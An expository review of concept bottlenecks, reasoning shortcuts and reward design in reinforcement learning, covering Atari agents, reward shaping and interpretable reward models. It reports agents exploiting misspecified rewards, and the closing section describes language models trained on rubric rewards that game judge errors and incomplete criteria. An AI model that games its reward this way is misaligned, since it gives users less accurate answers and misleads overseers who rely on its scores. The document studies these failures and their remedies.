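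Varied combinations may not protect predictors against deliberate manipulation. Raman and colleagues also trained predictors on simple pictures in which the shape at one position gave no information about the shape at another. The predictors reached perfect accuracy, but the researchers could still shift predictions by at least 0.4 on average by searching for the most damaging changes elsewhere in the picture. This is a much harsher test than a paddle that stops moving, because such changes can be unlike anything in the training data.

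### Right answers from wrong concepts

Researchers have also studied when a system can learn concepts with the wrong meanings and still give the right answers. Most of this work is on neuro-symbolic systems, in which a neural network estimates concepts and logical rules compute the answer from them. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a set of learnt concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true concepts.

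The main example is a car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. It can classify pedestrians as red lights and still stop whenever it should. If engineers reuse its concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at a pedestrian.

Marconato and colleagues show how to count these shortcuts. A reading $\alpha$ assigns a predicted set of concept values to each true set $g$, and the rule $\beta$ turns concept values into an answer. The number of readings that give the right answer in every training situation is

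$$\sum_{\alpha}\mathbb{1}\Big\{\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in training}\Big\}$$

The car can face four situations: neither hazard, a red light only, a pedestrian only, or both. It must read "neither" correctly, or it would stop for no reason. It can read each of the other three as any of those three and still act correctly, because all of them require it to stop. That gives $3^3=27$ ways to read the full set of situations. Of these, 26 are shortcuts, and no amount of driving data would rule any of them out.

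Labelling both concepts in one of the "stop" situations reduces the number of possible readings to 9, and labelling them in all three leaves only the correct one. If people label only pedestrians, but in every situation, four readings remain. All four are right about pedestrians, but three are wrong about the red light in at least one situation with a pedestrian. If the labelled images never show a red light on its own, the car can still read that situation in three ways.

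This agrees with the same paper's general result that only the intended reading remains when every concept is labelled in every possible situation. The result assumes that the picture always determines the concept values and that training reaches an exact optimum. A flickering ball violates the first assumption. If the paddle is informative often enough, a predictor may then do best by using it, even with labels for every situation.

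In experiments, concept labels helped much less reliably than this. Marconato and colleagues trained three systems to add two handwritten digits, using 16 of the 100 possible pairs. Each pair had two even or two odd digits, so a system could swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get every sum right. With concept labels as the only remedy, the systems' F1 scores for recognising the digits, which penalise both missed and false detections, were 0.1, 0.2 and 21.5 out of 100. Adding a penalty that encouraged the systems to use all the digits equally often raised the scores to 88.0, 98.6 and 41.5.

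They also used real driving scenes with 21 concepts, where labels raised the concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered the score for choosing the right action from 71.4 to 68.2. The lower action score resembles the drop from 99% to 95% in the Pong example, but poor labels may also have contributed, since they marked the necessary concepts as absent in many scenes that called for a left turn.

A few well-chosen examples can sometimes be enough to remove shortcuts. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) notes that nine pairs of digits from 1 to 9 add up to 10, so the sum alone cannot identify the digits, but one labelled image of each digit can resolve the ambiguity. In a toy addition task from *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), two additional sums removed every shortcut. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in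 Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) provides an algorithm that checks whether a set of rules allows only one interpretation and adds constraints if it does not. The check is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Designers can also restrict what the predictor sees. When Marconato and colleagues trained systems on all pairs of digits, between 83% and 100% of them learnt a shortcut. None did when the network had to read each digit separately. In Pong, designers could hide the opponent's paddle from the ball-height predictor by blanking out the strip of screen where the paddle moves. To do this, they need to know which feature is spurious. The restriction isn't always sufficient, since the systems trained on 16 pairs still learnt shortcuts even though they read each digit separately.

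Most of these results assume that people have written the rule from concepts to answers in advance. A reinforcement learning agent usually has to learn its action selector as well, which is closer to the setting studied in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's example, a model has to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, but its training data contain no pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can answer every training question correctly by extracting only whether each digit is odd (1) or even (0) and subtracting the second value from the first. It then fails on the missing pairs. Remedies that work when the rule is fixed often failed when the model also had to learn the rule, even in combination. Correct concepts don't fully solve the problem either, because a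 learnt rule can use them in a way that works only on the training data.

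## Evidence from Atari games: finding and removing shortcuts

In Pong, an agent learned a rule that uses correct concepts but works only under training conditions. Delfosse and colleagues discovered this paddle shortcut by building agents whose decisions a person can read step by step, which they did for nine Atari games. Some of these researchers and other colleagues have since tested agents of this kind on edited versions of many Atari games, with more mixed results.

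### From objects to a readable decision

The team calls its agents SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, because information passes through two bottlenecks in a row:

$$s_t \xrightarrow{\ \omega\ } \Omega_t \xrightarrow{\ \mu\ } \Gamma_t \xrightarrow{\ \rho\ } a_t$$

The object extractor $\omega$ turns the latest frames $s_t$ into a list of objects $\Omega_t$, with each object's class (such as "ball"), present and previous coordinates, size, colour and orientation. The relation extractor $\mu$ turns this list into relational concepts $\Gamma_t$, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one of them. The action selector $\rho$ then chooses the action $a_t$. Together, $\omega$ and $\mu$ do the job of the concept predictor $g$ in a simpler bottleneck.

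The relation extractor applies formulas that its designers chose in advance, and none of it is learned. Suppose the ball in Pong is 90 pixels from the top of the screen, was at 86 one step earlier, and the agent's paddle is at 110. The formulas then show that the ball is 20 pixels above the paddle and moving down 4 pixels a step. The designers can also let a plain property, such as the ball's height, pass through unchanged.

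Training the action selector takes two steps. First, a small neural network with two layers of 64 units learns from reward, using PPO. Then an algorithm called VIPER trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the network. VIPER gives the most weight to states where a wrong action would lose the most reward. In one state of the game Skiing, for example, the tree steered right because the signed distance from the skier to the left flag was more than 15 pixels. Because the tree then plays the game itself, anyone who follows its questions can see the actual reason for each move.

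Trees need the relational concepts more than networks do, because a network can subtract one coordinate from another by itself, while each question in a tree only compares a single value with a threshold. When Delfosse and colleagues removed these concepts, the trees' scores fell on six of the nine games, while the networks' scores fell noticeably only on Seaquest.

SCoBots have no residual. In the main experiments they also have no trained concept predictor, because a program called OCAtari reads the objects from the game's memory. These experiments therefore test only how the action selector contributes to shortcuts, using concept values that are nearly always right.

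### The opponent's paddle

In the Pong state that Delfosse and colleagues examined, the tree chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Nobody had reported this before, although Pong is one of the oldest test games in the field. The finding led the team to study the opponent's movement, and they discovered that the opponent's paddle follows the ball.

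To measure how closely the two heights are related, they let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The Pearson correlation, which measures how close two quantities are to a straight-line relationship, was 99.6%. The correlation may be somewhat lower in skilled play, since a good player wins points with shots the opponent can't reach in time.

Delfosse and colleagues attribute the preference for the paddle to the ball's flicker. That is plausible for agents that learn from pixels, but less convincing for the SCoBots, which read object positions from the game's memory. The paddle and ball positions are so highly correlated that the agent may have needed no particular reason to prefer the paddle.

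Importance maps, also called saliency maps, had not revealed the problem. For pixel-based agents trained with PPO and with DQN, an older algorithm that learns how much return each action will bring, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. This fits two explanations. The agent could be aiming past its opponent, which requires taking account of all three objects, or it could be using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. The maps indicate which objects matter to the decision, but a viewer has to guess how the agent uses them.

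Two edited versions of Pong distinguish between the explanations. In the first, called NoEnemy, the opponent is invisible but plays as usual. In the second, LazyEnemy, the opponent stops moving after returning the ball. When trained on ordinary Pong and tested on NoEnemy, both the pixel agents and the SCoBots with no concepts removed did no better than random play.

A readable list of concepts made the shortcut visible but did not prevent it. The SCoBot's concepts included the ball's exact position, but it relied on the opponent's paddle because its reward did not favour using the ball instead. The opponent's position was also among its concepts, so the first condition for blocking a shortcut did not hold.

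Delfosse and colleagues repaired the agent by concept pruning: they deleted the opponent from the list of objects, which also removed every relation that involved it. If they had deleted only the distance between the paddles, the network could still have used the opponent's height. The retrained SCoBot played both ordinary Pong and NoEnemy. In ordinary Pong, where a perfect score is 21, it averaged 17.5, compared with 17.2 for the unpruned SCoBot and 16.4 for the pixel agent. These differences are well within the variation between runs.

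Pruning therefore did not measurably reduce the agent's performance here. The agent can win with steep shots that the opponent rarely returns, and it doesn't need the opponent's position to hit them.

### What the Pong experiment leaves open

The pruned agent's success in NoEnemy adds little evidence. The opponent is invisible but plays as before, so an agent that never receives the opponent's position gets the same input as in the ordinary game. The agent's score of 17.5 is more informative, because it means the remaining concepts are enough to play well.

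NoEnemy is a weak test of the unpruned agents for a different reason. They never saw a missing paddle in training, so even a policy that used the opponent only a little might still fail without it. LazyEnemy is a better test because both paddles and the ball stay in view and only the relationship between them changes.

Delfosse and colleagues also pruned many things at once. For Pong, they removed the opponent, colour, orientation, five kinds of relation and two redundant actions. This hardly affects the conclusion about the shortcut, since an agent cannot follow a paddle it has no information about. But it makes the scores harder to interpret, because the other deletions may have helped the agent learn. Pruning also cut the average training time for SCoBots across the nine games from about twelve and a half hours to about seven and a half.

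In Boxing, pruning seems to have hurt the agent, which scored 97.1 without it and 69.0 with it. The researchers had removed concepts they considered unimportant, including the boxers' previous positions and every relation except distance, so the agent had no direct information about which way its opponent was moving.

The researchers who pruned the Pong agent had just discovered its flaw, so the experiment tests whether they could repair a known shortcut. It does not measure how often an outside expert would notice an unknown shortcut in a large tree, or how many useful concepts that expert would delete while looking for it. The researchers also had to work out how the opponent was programmed before they could explain the tree's odd preference.

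Each agent had three training runs of 20 million frames. SCoBots matched or beat the pixel agents on most of the games, but 20 million frames is short for learning from pixels. In Asterix, the pixel agent scored 2,127 and the pruned SCoBot scored 5,043. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) trained a PPO agent on pixels for ten times as long, and it scored 8,588. The comparison is rough because the setups differed in other ways, but SCoBots are probably as good as pixel agents only when training is short.

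### Finding the objects in the picture

A SCoBot that reads the game's memory has an advantage that no robot or camera system would have. Delfosse and colleagues tried to allow for this by adding errors to the object list, hiding each object 5% of the time and randomly shifting positions, typically by about 3 pixels in each direction. Agents with a neural action selector learned about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo.

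However, random errors are the easiest kind to tolerate because they carry no information about the rest of the scene. A trained detector's errors may depend on other objects, such as the opponent's paddle.

In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) replaced the memory reader with a detector that works from pixels and needs no concept labels. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture and then reconstructs it, with separate codes for the individual objects and the background. Extra training terms encourage it to find moving objects and to give the same object similar codes from frame to frame. A clustering step sorts the objects into classes, and a tracker links them over time so that the relation extractor can compute their speeds.

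The agent played Pong well with pruned concepts. With a neural network selecting actions, it scored 16.8 using detected objects and 19.0 using objects read from memory. When the network was converted into readable if-then rules, the scores were 14.4 and 15.0. Without pruning, the network still scored 16.8 with detected objects, but the rules extracted from it scored −7.6, so a person reading them would have been studying a much worse player than the network.

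Each average comes from only five test episodes, and the averages depended heavily on network size. With one hidden layer instead of two, the pruned agent with detected objects scored −1.0.

Results were worse in Boxing, where the best neural agent scored 65.0 with detected objects and 97.0 with objects read from the game's memory. The best set of rules scored 51.8 with detected objects. In Skiing, the detector mistook many trees for the skier, and Grandien and colleagues did not train an agent, partly because the game's reward is hard to learn from. They describe the general problem as an accumulation of errors, since each stage depends on the output of the previous one.

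In Pong, the detector often failed to find the ball, which would make an agent more likely to rely on the opponent's paddle. The scores come from ordinary Pong, where relying on the paddle would not lower them, so they can't be used to tell whether the agent did. The experiment also doesn't test the most important case for concept-level supervision, in which a predictor trained on labels learns to infer the ball's height from the paddle. A detector that has to redraw the ball in the right place is less likely to do this.

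### Making the games easier

One edited game can expose one shortcut, so researchers needed many edited games to look for others. *HackAtari* (2024) initially provided 50 variations on 16 games, and by 2025 it had 224 variations on 33 games.

The games' source code is not public, so the variations work by overwriting values in memory while a game runs. For LazyEnemy, the researchers found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever that value shows that the ball is moving towards the agent, the program resets the opponent's vertical position to what it was one step before, so the opponent stands still.

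Blüml and colleagues used 32 variations on 17 games, and they mostly chose ones that make a game easier or leave it equally hard. If an agent does worse on a harder game, the difficulty may be the whole explanation. If it does worse when the cars in a road-crossing game have stopped, difficulty is ruled out. They tested the agents without further training and measured the change in score as

$$PC=\frac{(M_{\text{mod}}-R_{\text{mod}})-(M_{\text{orig}}-R_{\text{orig}})}{|M_{\text{orig}}-R_{\text{orig}}|}$$

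where $M$ is the agent's score, $R$ is the score of random play, and the labels "orig" and "mod" mark the original and modified games. A result of −100% means that the agent has fallen to the level of random play.

Pixel agents did very badly on some of these tests. In Freeway, a player guides a chicken across a road and scores a point for each crossing. With the cars stopped, DQN's score fell from 27 to 0 and PPO's from 31 to about 8. In Breakout, PPO scored 391 with the usual colours and 4 when the paddle and the ball were red. Moving the shields in Space Invaders three pixels to the right cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475.

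### The human comparison

Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to test whether the variations are really easier for human players. According to the paper's appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble, so the results are based on 128 people. One passage in the paper gives the number as 134.

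Each person played one of 15 games, so each game had eight or nine players. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for 15 minutes and then played one variation for another 15. Scores rose from the original to the variation in 13 of the 15 games, usually by a lot. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze.

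This supports the claim that most of the variations are no harder for people. It is weaker evidence of how much better people adapt than machines, because the researchers picked variations on which most agents had done badly and on which they expected people to do well. Everyone also played the variation last, after about half an hour of practice, and could keep learning as they played, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. Some players may also have known what to expect, since a sample instruction page for Freeway states that all the cars are stopped.

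The measure also compares each player only with their own earlier score. In Pong this matters a great deal, as the averages show:

| Player | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN and three later variants of it | 5 to 20 | −18 to −13 |
| PPO, from pixels | 18 | −15 |
| PPO, from pixels with the background blanked out | 18 | 12 |
| IMPALA, from pixels | 9 | 6 |
| People | −15 | −12 |
| Random play | −21 | −21 |

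By the formula, PPO's score changed by −85% and people's by about +55%. But people lost heavily in both versions, and PPO after its collapse was only about three points behind them. The Pong results establish that PPO's skill depended on how the opponent moved, but not that people improved, because the uncertainty ranges for the two human averages overlap almost completely.

Two agents in the table avoided the shortcut, although both could see the opponent's paddle and neither had a concept bottleneck. Blanking out the background was enough to keep PPO winning against the lazy opponent, even though these agents had a fifth of the usual training. The shortcut in Pong, though common, can therefore be avoided without pruning the opponent, but it isn't clear why these two agents avoided it.

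### Agents with concepts and an agent without them

Across all the variations, SCoBots lost the least of any agent type, about 20% of their normalised score. They lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 games with a human comparison. Blüml and colleagues found that colour changes had little effect on SCoBots. This is largely because an action selector that receives no colour concept can't respond to colour. In Boxing, turning the player red left the SCoBot's score at 51, while the pixel-based PPO agent's score fell from 99 to −1.

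But most changes to how a game works caused large drops in score for all the agents that worked from objects. SCoBots handled some of these changes, and their score in Freeway rose from 30 to 41 when the cars were stopped. In Frostbite, however, where the player jumps between floating blocks of ice, their score fell from 1,931 to 70 when the blocks were lined up and stationary. In the new Ms. Pac-Man maze it fell from 3,620 to 90, less than half what random play scores there.

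The 20% figure makes SCoBots look somewhat more robust than they are, because they often started from lower scores. In ordinary Breakout, SCoBots scored 21 and PPO scored 391. In Amidar, a maze game, SCoBots scored 116 and PPO scored 1,052. A weak agent's score can drop only slightly because the agent never learned the skills that a variation would disrupt.

IMPALA, a pixel-based method that uses no concepts and gathers experience from many copies of a game at once, had the best average on the modified games, above the level of expert human players. However, it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games with a human comparison. Its average stayed high because it scores so far above experts in some games that it remains well above them even after losing points. In Space Invaders, for example, moving the shields by three pixels cut its score from 11,514 to 8,252, but an expert scores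 about 1,700.

Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's way of collecting data and its smoother updates may explain the result, but they did not test this. IMPALA's network could be another reason. They write in the main text that it was more complex than the other agents' networks, but in an appendix they describe their own PPO agents as using the same type. If the appendix is right, the network alone can't explain the difference between IMPALA and PPO.

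### When a drop means a shortcut

Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents which fail on easier games must have learned shortcuts. The evidence is strong in Pong, because the decision tree identified the feature and the edited game then changed it. For many of the other variations, the only evidence is a lower score.

Some drops in score have explanations other than shortcuts. In Kangaroo, agents earn their points by punching monkeys, so their scores fall almost to zero in a variation that removes the monkeys. That drop is at least partly due to a misspecified reward. In Frostbite, blocks that stand still make the game easier for a person, but the agents may have had no practice with them, which would make their drop a failure of skill.

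*JAXtari* (2026), a newer set of Atari-style games built for easy editing, similarly criticises robustness tests in general for not isolating which assumptions about a game an agent has learned. Readable concepts help here because they suggest which feature to change next. Without the tree, someone testing the Pong agent would have had to come up with the idea of freezing the opponent on their own.

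The form of the concepts also affects how well an agent copes with change. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) compares two transformer agents that received the same objects from game memory in 13 Atari games. One agent received each object's position on the screen, and the other received each object's position relative to the player. With relative positions, a cauldron five squares to the right of the player in Asterix has the same description on every platform, so the agent has to learn the right response only once.

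On the *HackAtari* variations, the agent given screen positions lost 30% of its score, while the agent given relative positions lost 4%. The agent with relative positions also scored about twice as high on the original games, so a low starting score does not explain its small drop. Both agents had the same objects, so the gain came from how the designers described them.

Relative positions help when the irrelevant feature is a location on the screen, but not in Pong, where the concept the SCoBot used for its shortcut, the distance between the two paddles, is itself a relative position.

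## Writing the objective in terms of concepts

Better concepts don't help when the reward is wrong. In the game Kangaroo, punching monkeys earns more points than rescuing the joey. Delfosse and colleagues gave their agents the position of every object, but without further guidance the agents stayed on the bottom floor and punched monkeys. These agents and the ones that learnt from pixels all scored fairly well, but none completed the levels.

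A concept bottleneck doesn't change which behaviour earns the highest return, so more accurate concepts only make the agent better at punching. To change what the agent pursues, designers have to change the reward, and they can write the new one using the concepts.

### A reward for progress

Delfosse and colleagues write the additional reward as a weighted sum of concept values:

$$R^{\text{exp}}(\Gamma_t)=\sum_{g\in\Gamma_t}\alpha_g\,g$$

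$\Gamma_t$ is the list of relational concepts at step $t$, and the designers choose a coefficient $\alpha_g$ for each one. A positive coefficient rewards a high value, a negative one penalises it, and zero leaves the concept out. The agent trains on the sum of this concept-based reward and the game's own reward. If the ball in Pong is 20 pixels from the paddle and that distance has a coefficient of −0.01, the agent's reward falls by 0.2 at that step.

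For Kangaroo, the researchers describe a reward based on the distance to the joey, but the code in the paper's appendix instead rewards movement along the route, which zigzags up four platforms. The agent earns a point for each pixel it moves to the right on two of the platforms and to the left on the other two. It also earns a fifth of a point for each pixel it climbs. Moving back along the route loses the points earned by moving forward. With this reward added, the agents completed 100% of the level. The researchers had also pruned some concepts, but pruning doesn't change which behaviour earns points, so the new reward is the more likely cause.

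That code does not include the joey's position. The designers knew the route and wrote it into the reward, which works as long as the route leads to the joey. If someone moved the joey to another platform, the reward would still favour the zigzag, and the agent would probably still follow it. A corrected reward can therefore be misspecified again in a new level.

### Stopping between the flags

In Skiing, the player must pass between pairs of flags. The game deducts a few points at each step for the time taken and gives a large reward for the flags only at the end of the run, so an agent can't easily learn which moves earned it. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward for being horizontally close to the next two flags, but the agent learnt to stop between them.

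An agent rewarded for being in a place earns that reward at every step it stays there. With one point per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a skier who passes through in five steps earns a discounted total of about 4.9 points, while one who never leaves earns 100. The team then added a reward for downhill speed, and the guided agents reached human scores. Pixel agents and unguided concept agents did worse than random play.

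The paper gives two versions of the flag reward, one based on the distance to the flags and the other on the change in that distance since the previous step. As printed, both appear to reward moving away from the flags, presumably because of sign errors. The choice of version matters more than these errors, because a skier who stands still gets no reward under the version based on change.

Rewards written by language models can have similar faults. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes, and that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which behaviour is best. In *OCALM* (2024), a language model wrote reward functions for four Atari games from descriptions of the objects. When the prompts told the model to use relations between objects, the agents improved at all four games without access to the real score.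 Without that instruction, the reward for Freeway was useless because its code failed to identify the chicken that the player controls.

### Waiting for a point in Pong

Pong's own reward is correct but rare. To beat the opponent, the agent usually has to hit the ball with the outer 3 pixels at either end of its 16-pixel paddle, which produces a steep shot. Delfosse and colleagues estimate that a random agent does this successfully about 3% of the time:

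$$\frac{6}{156}\times0.78\approx0.03$$

The ball can arrive at 156 heights. For a given paddle position, 6 of them produce a steep shot, and the opponent catches about 22% of steep shots. A random agent therefore has about a 3% chance of scoring on each attempt and needs about 33 attempts on average. Each attempt takes roughly 60 steps, so the first reward should arrive after about 2,000 steps. In the experiment, the random agent's first reward took 2,230 steps on average.

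Adding a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball cut the wait for a winning shot early in training to about 820 steps. But this reward is highest when the centre of the paddle is level with the ball, and winning shots come from the paddle's ends. If the reward's coefficient were too large, an agent might learn to return every ball flat and never win a point.

Delfosse and colleagues also observed that agents trained with this reward did not rely on the opponent's paddle. They give no figures for this, and the reward alone does not guarantee it. The opponent's paddle is nearly always level with the ball, so an agent that followed the paddle would also earn most of the extra reward. But the opponent moves with a small delay, which may have made the ball the better guide, since the new reward penalises even small gaps.

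### Additions that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers can use potential-based shaping to avoid rewarding an agent for standing still or going in circles. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which additions to a reward are certain to leave the best policy unchanged.

In a lecture on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle on a row of four positions leading to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each move, except the move that reaches the goal, which earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so riding forward and back earns 1 point each time. Without discounting, the agent earns the most by riding back and forth forever instead of reaching the goal. The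 same problem occurred in a 1998 experiment, where an agent rewarded for riding towards a goal rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The remedy is to give each state a number, its potential $\Phi(s)$, and add only the change in potential:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

If the potential rises by 3 with each position, a move forward still earns 2 points but a move back now loses 4. Riding forward and back loses 2 points in total, the same as before the designer added anything.

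Over a run of $T$ steps, the additions sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent's actions can't affect that term, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount from a given starting state. The best policy remains the best, and a policy that was nearly as good remains so.

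The potential must be zero wherever a run can end. Otherwise, an agent could gain by ending the run in a state with a high potential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added in the step before, but no step follows the last one to subtract the potential it added.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other transformation, apart from rescaling the whole reward, can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee holds even if the potential is wrong or changes during training. A poor potential may slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best. Training may still fail to find that policy. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework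 for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the guarantee needs further conditions in current systems, which may reuse old experience and rescale rewards.

A designer can define the potential in terms of concepts. In one of the original experiments, an agent had to collect numbered flags in order on a grid, and the potential rose with each flag it collected. For Pong, the potential could be minus the distance between the paddle and the ball. This would help the agent score its first points without making flat returns more valuable than winning.

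### Why Kangaroo needs a different addition

Potential-based shaping can't repair Kangaroo's reward, because it would leave punching monkeys as the best policy. Suppose that punching earns 10 points in a run and a rescue earns 6, and that progress to the joey is worth 8 more. (These numbers are invented, and the example ignores discounting.)

| Reward | Punching monkeys | Rescuing the joey |
|---|---|---|
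| The game's own reward | 10 | 6 |
| With a progress reward that the agent keeps | 10 | 14 |
| With a potential-based progress reward | 10 | 6 |

In the last row, the agent earns the 8 points on the way up and loses them when the run ends. It might discover the rescue sooner, but with enough training it should go back to the monkeys.

The reward in Delfosse and colleagues' code resembles a change in potential, since moving back cancels the reward for moving forward. But it has no discount factor and does not subtract the accumulated reward at the end of an episode, so the agent keeps what it earned by climbing. The code also gives no reward or penalty at the start of an episode or just after a crash. If a crash means a lost life, an agent could in principle climb, lose a life and earn the reward for the same climb again. The agents completed the level anyway, so this did not become a serious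 problem.

Potential-based shaping doesn't fix goal misgeneralisation either. In CoinRun's training levels, shaping changes the returns for heading to the coin and heading to the wall by the same amount, so the two returns stay equal. Shaping may affect which policy the agent learns first, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the right one. A reward for being near the coin also fails to distinguish the two policies if the coin is always next to the wall.

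### Bonuses from explanations

Writing a concept-based reward involves deciding when to give the agent a bonus and how large the bonus should be. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) automated the first decision by training a model to match game moves with short explanations built from concepts. In the board game Connect 4, the concepts included blocking an opponent's win, holding the centre and making three in a row. When the model matched a move to one of these, the agent received a fixed bonus. The researchers set the size of each bonus by trying many values.

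The Connect 4 agent needed about 200,000 fewer training samples than an agent without bonuses to reach a similar win rate, though a caption in the paper gives the reduction as about 200 training steps. The model chose the wrong explanation 13.9% of the time, but learning was not significantly slower than with bonuses based on the correct concepts.

The saving does not include the data needed to train the matching model, which learnt from about 3 million examples. The correctly matched examples came from an agent that already played expertly. In Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the method did about as well as a reward designed by experts. Das and colleagues had taken the concepts from that same reward, which makes the result less impressive.

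The bonuses in Connect 4 are not potential-based, but the rules limit how much an agent can exploit them. Pieces stay on the board, so the agent can't make the same row of three twice. It could still delay a win to collect more bonuses, which is one reason to measure the win rate as well as the reward.

### Reward models with named scores

For language models, the reward often comes from another network, the reward model, which scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. It usually learns from pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. The standard formula for the probability that $y$ is better than $y'$ is $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A single score does not show whether a response scored well because it was accurate or because of its length.

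Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, put a concept layer before the total:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y)$$

Each $c_k$ scores the response on one of ten concepts, such as correctness, verbosity and safety. The weights $w_k$ depend on the prompt, so safety can count for more in a medical question than in a request for a poem. Suppose one response scores 1 point higher than another on correctness, which has a weight of 1.5, and 2 points higher on verbosity, which has a weight of −0.25. Its weighted total is 1 point higher, and the model gives it a 73% chance of being the better response.

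Labelling ten concepts for every pair is expensive, so Laguna and colleagues tested ways of choosing which labels to obtain. When they chose the labels expected to most reduce the model's uncertainty, the concept scores became accurate faster than when they chose at random, but accuracy at predicting preferences stayed about the same. The labels came from GPT-4o, so an accurate concept score is one that agrees with GPT-4o. The researchers did not test whether a language model trained on this reward would be less likely to exploit it.

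ArmoRM, an earlier reward model of this type, also combines named scores, 19 in all, using weights that depend on the prompt. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), it scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, but only 76.8 on the harder chat questions. *reward-lens* (2026) examined how ArmoRM forms its preferences and found that the layer at which a preference formed varied much more from one pair of responses to the next than in a reward model with a single score. People can see how the named scores add up to the final reward, but not how the model computes those scores.

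*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses no concept labels. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a network's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The reward is a weighted sum of those features, and GPT-4o describes each feature afterwards from the texts that activate it. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weights of some safety-related features, the rewards shifted on the intended examples and changed little elsewhere. This reward is easy to edit, but no label fixes what a feature means, so someone has to check GPT-4o's description before relying on it.

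### Satisfying the criteria without improving the answer

Errors in concept scores are more likely to be exploited when the scores are used in a reward than when they are used in a policy, because training reinforces whatever behaviour raises the reward. If a score is sometimes too high, the agent will tend to learn behaviour that produces those errors. The best evidence for this comes from rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for each prompt. A language model judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

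In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions and checked the training judge's decisions against a panel of three stronger models. They measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. In many cases, the response had met only one part of a two-part criterion. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

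Correct judging was not enough, because the rubrics were incomplete. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers had become more complete (+1.07) but less factually correct (−0.85) and much less concise (−2.91).

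About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on criteria for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose by 14.9 percentage points, while the share of other criteria met fell by 2.0. After weighting, that is a gain of roughly 13 points and a loss of less than 0.2. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a likely explanation but not a proven one. They trained each setup only once, and the judges without rubrics were also language models, which may share faults.

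*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the judge's part in this in a more controlled way. It gives the judge known biases so that researchers can observe how a policy comes to exploit each one.

A fixed list of criteria is easier to exploit than one that changes. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on full medical rubrics and tested it on separate medical questions. The training judge's scores for the model rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's scores peaked at 31.2% and then fell. They then dropped a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. Dropping half raised the stronger judge's average score over the last third of training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions.

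If several criteria repeat the same requirement, dropping them separately often leaves at least one copy. With three copies and a 50% chance of dropping each, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which further improved the stronger judge's scores.

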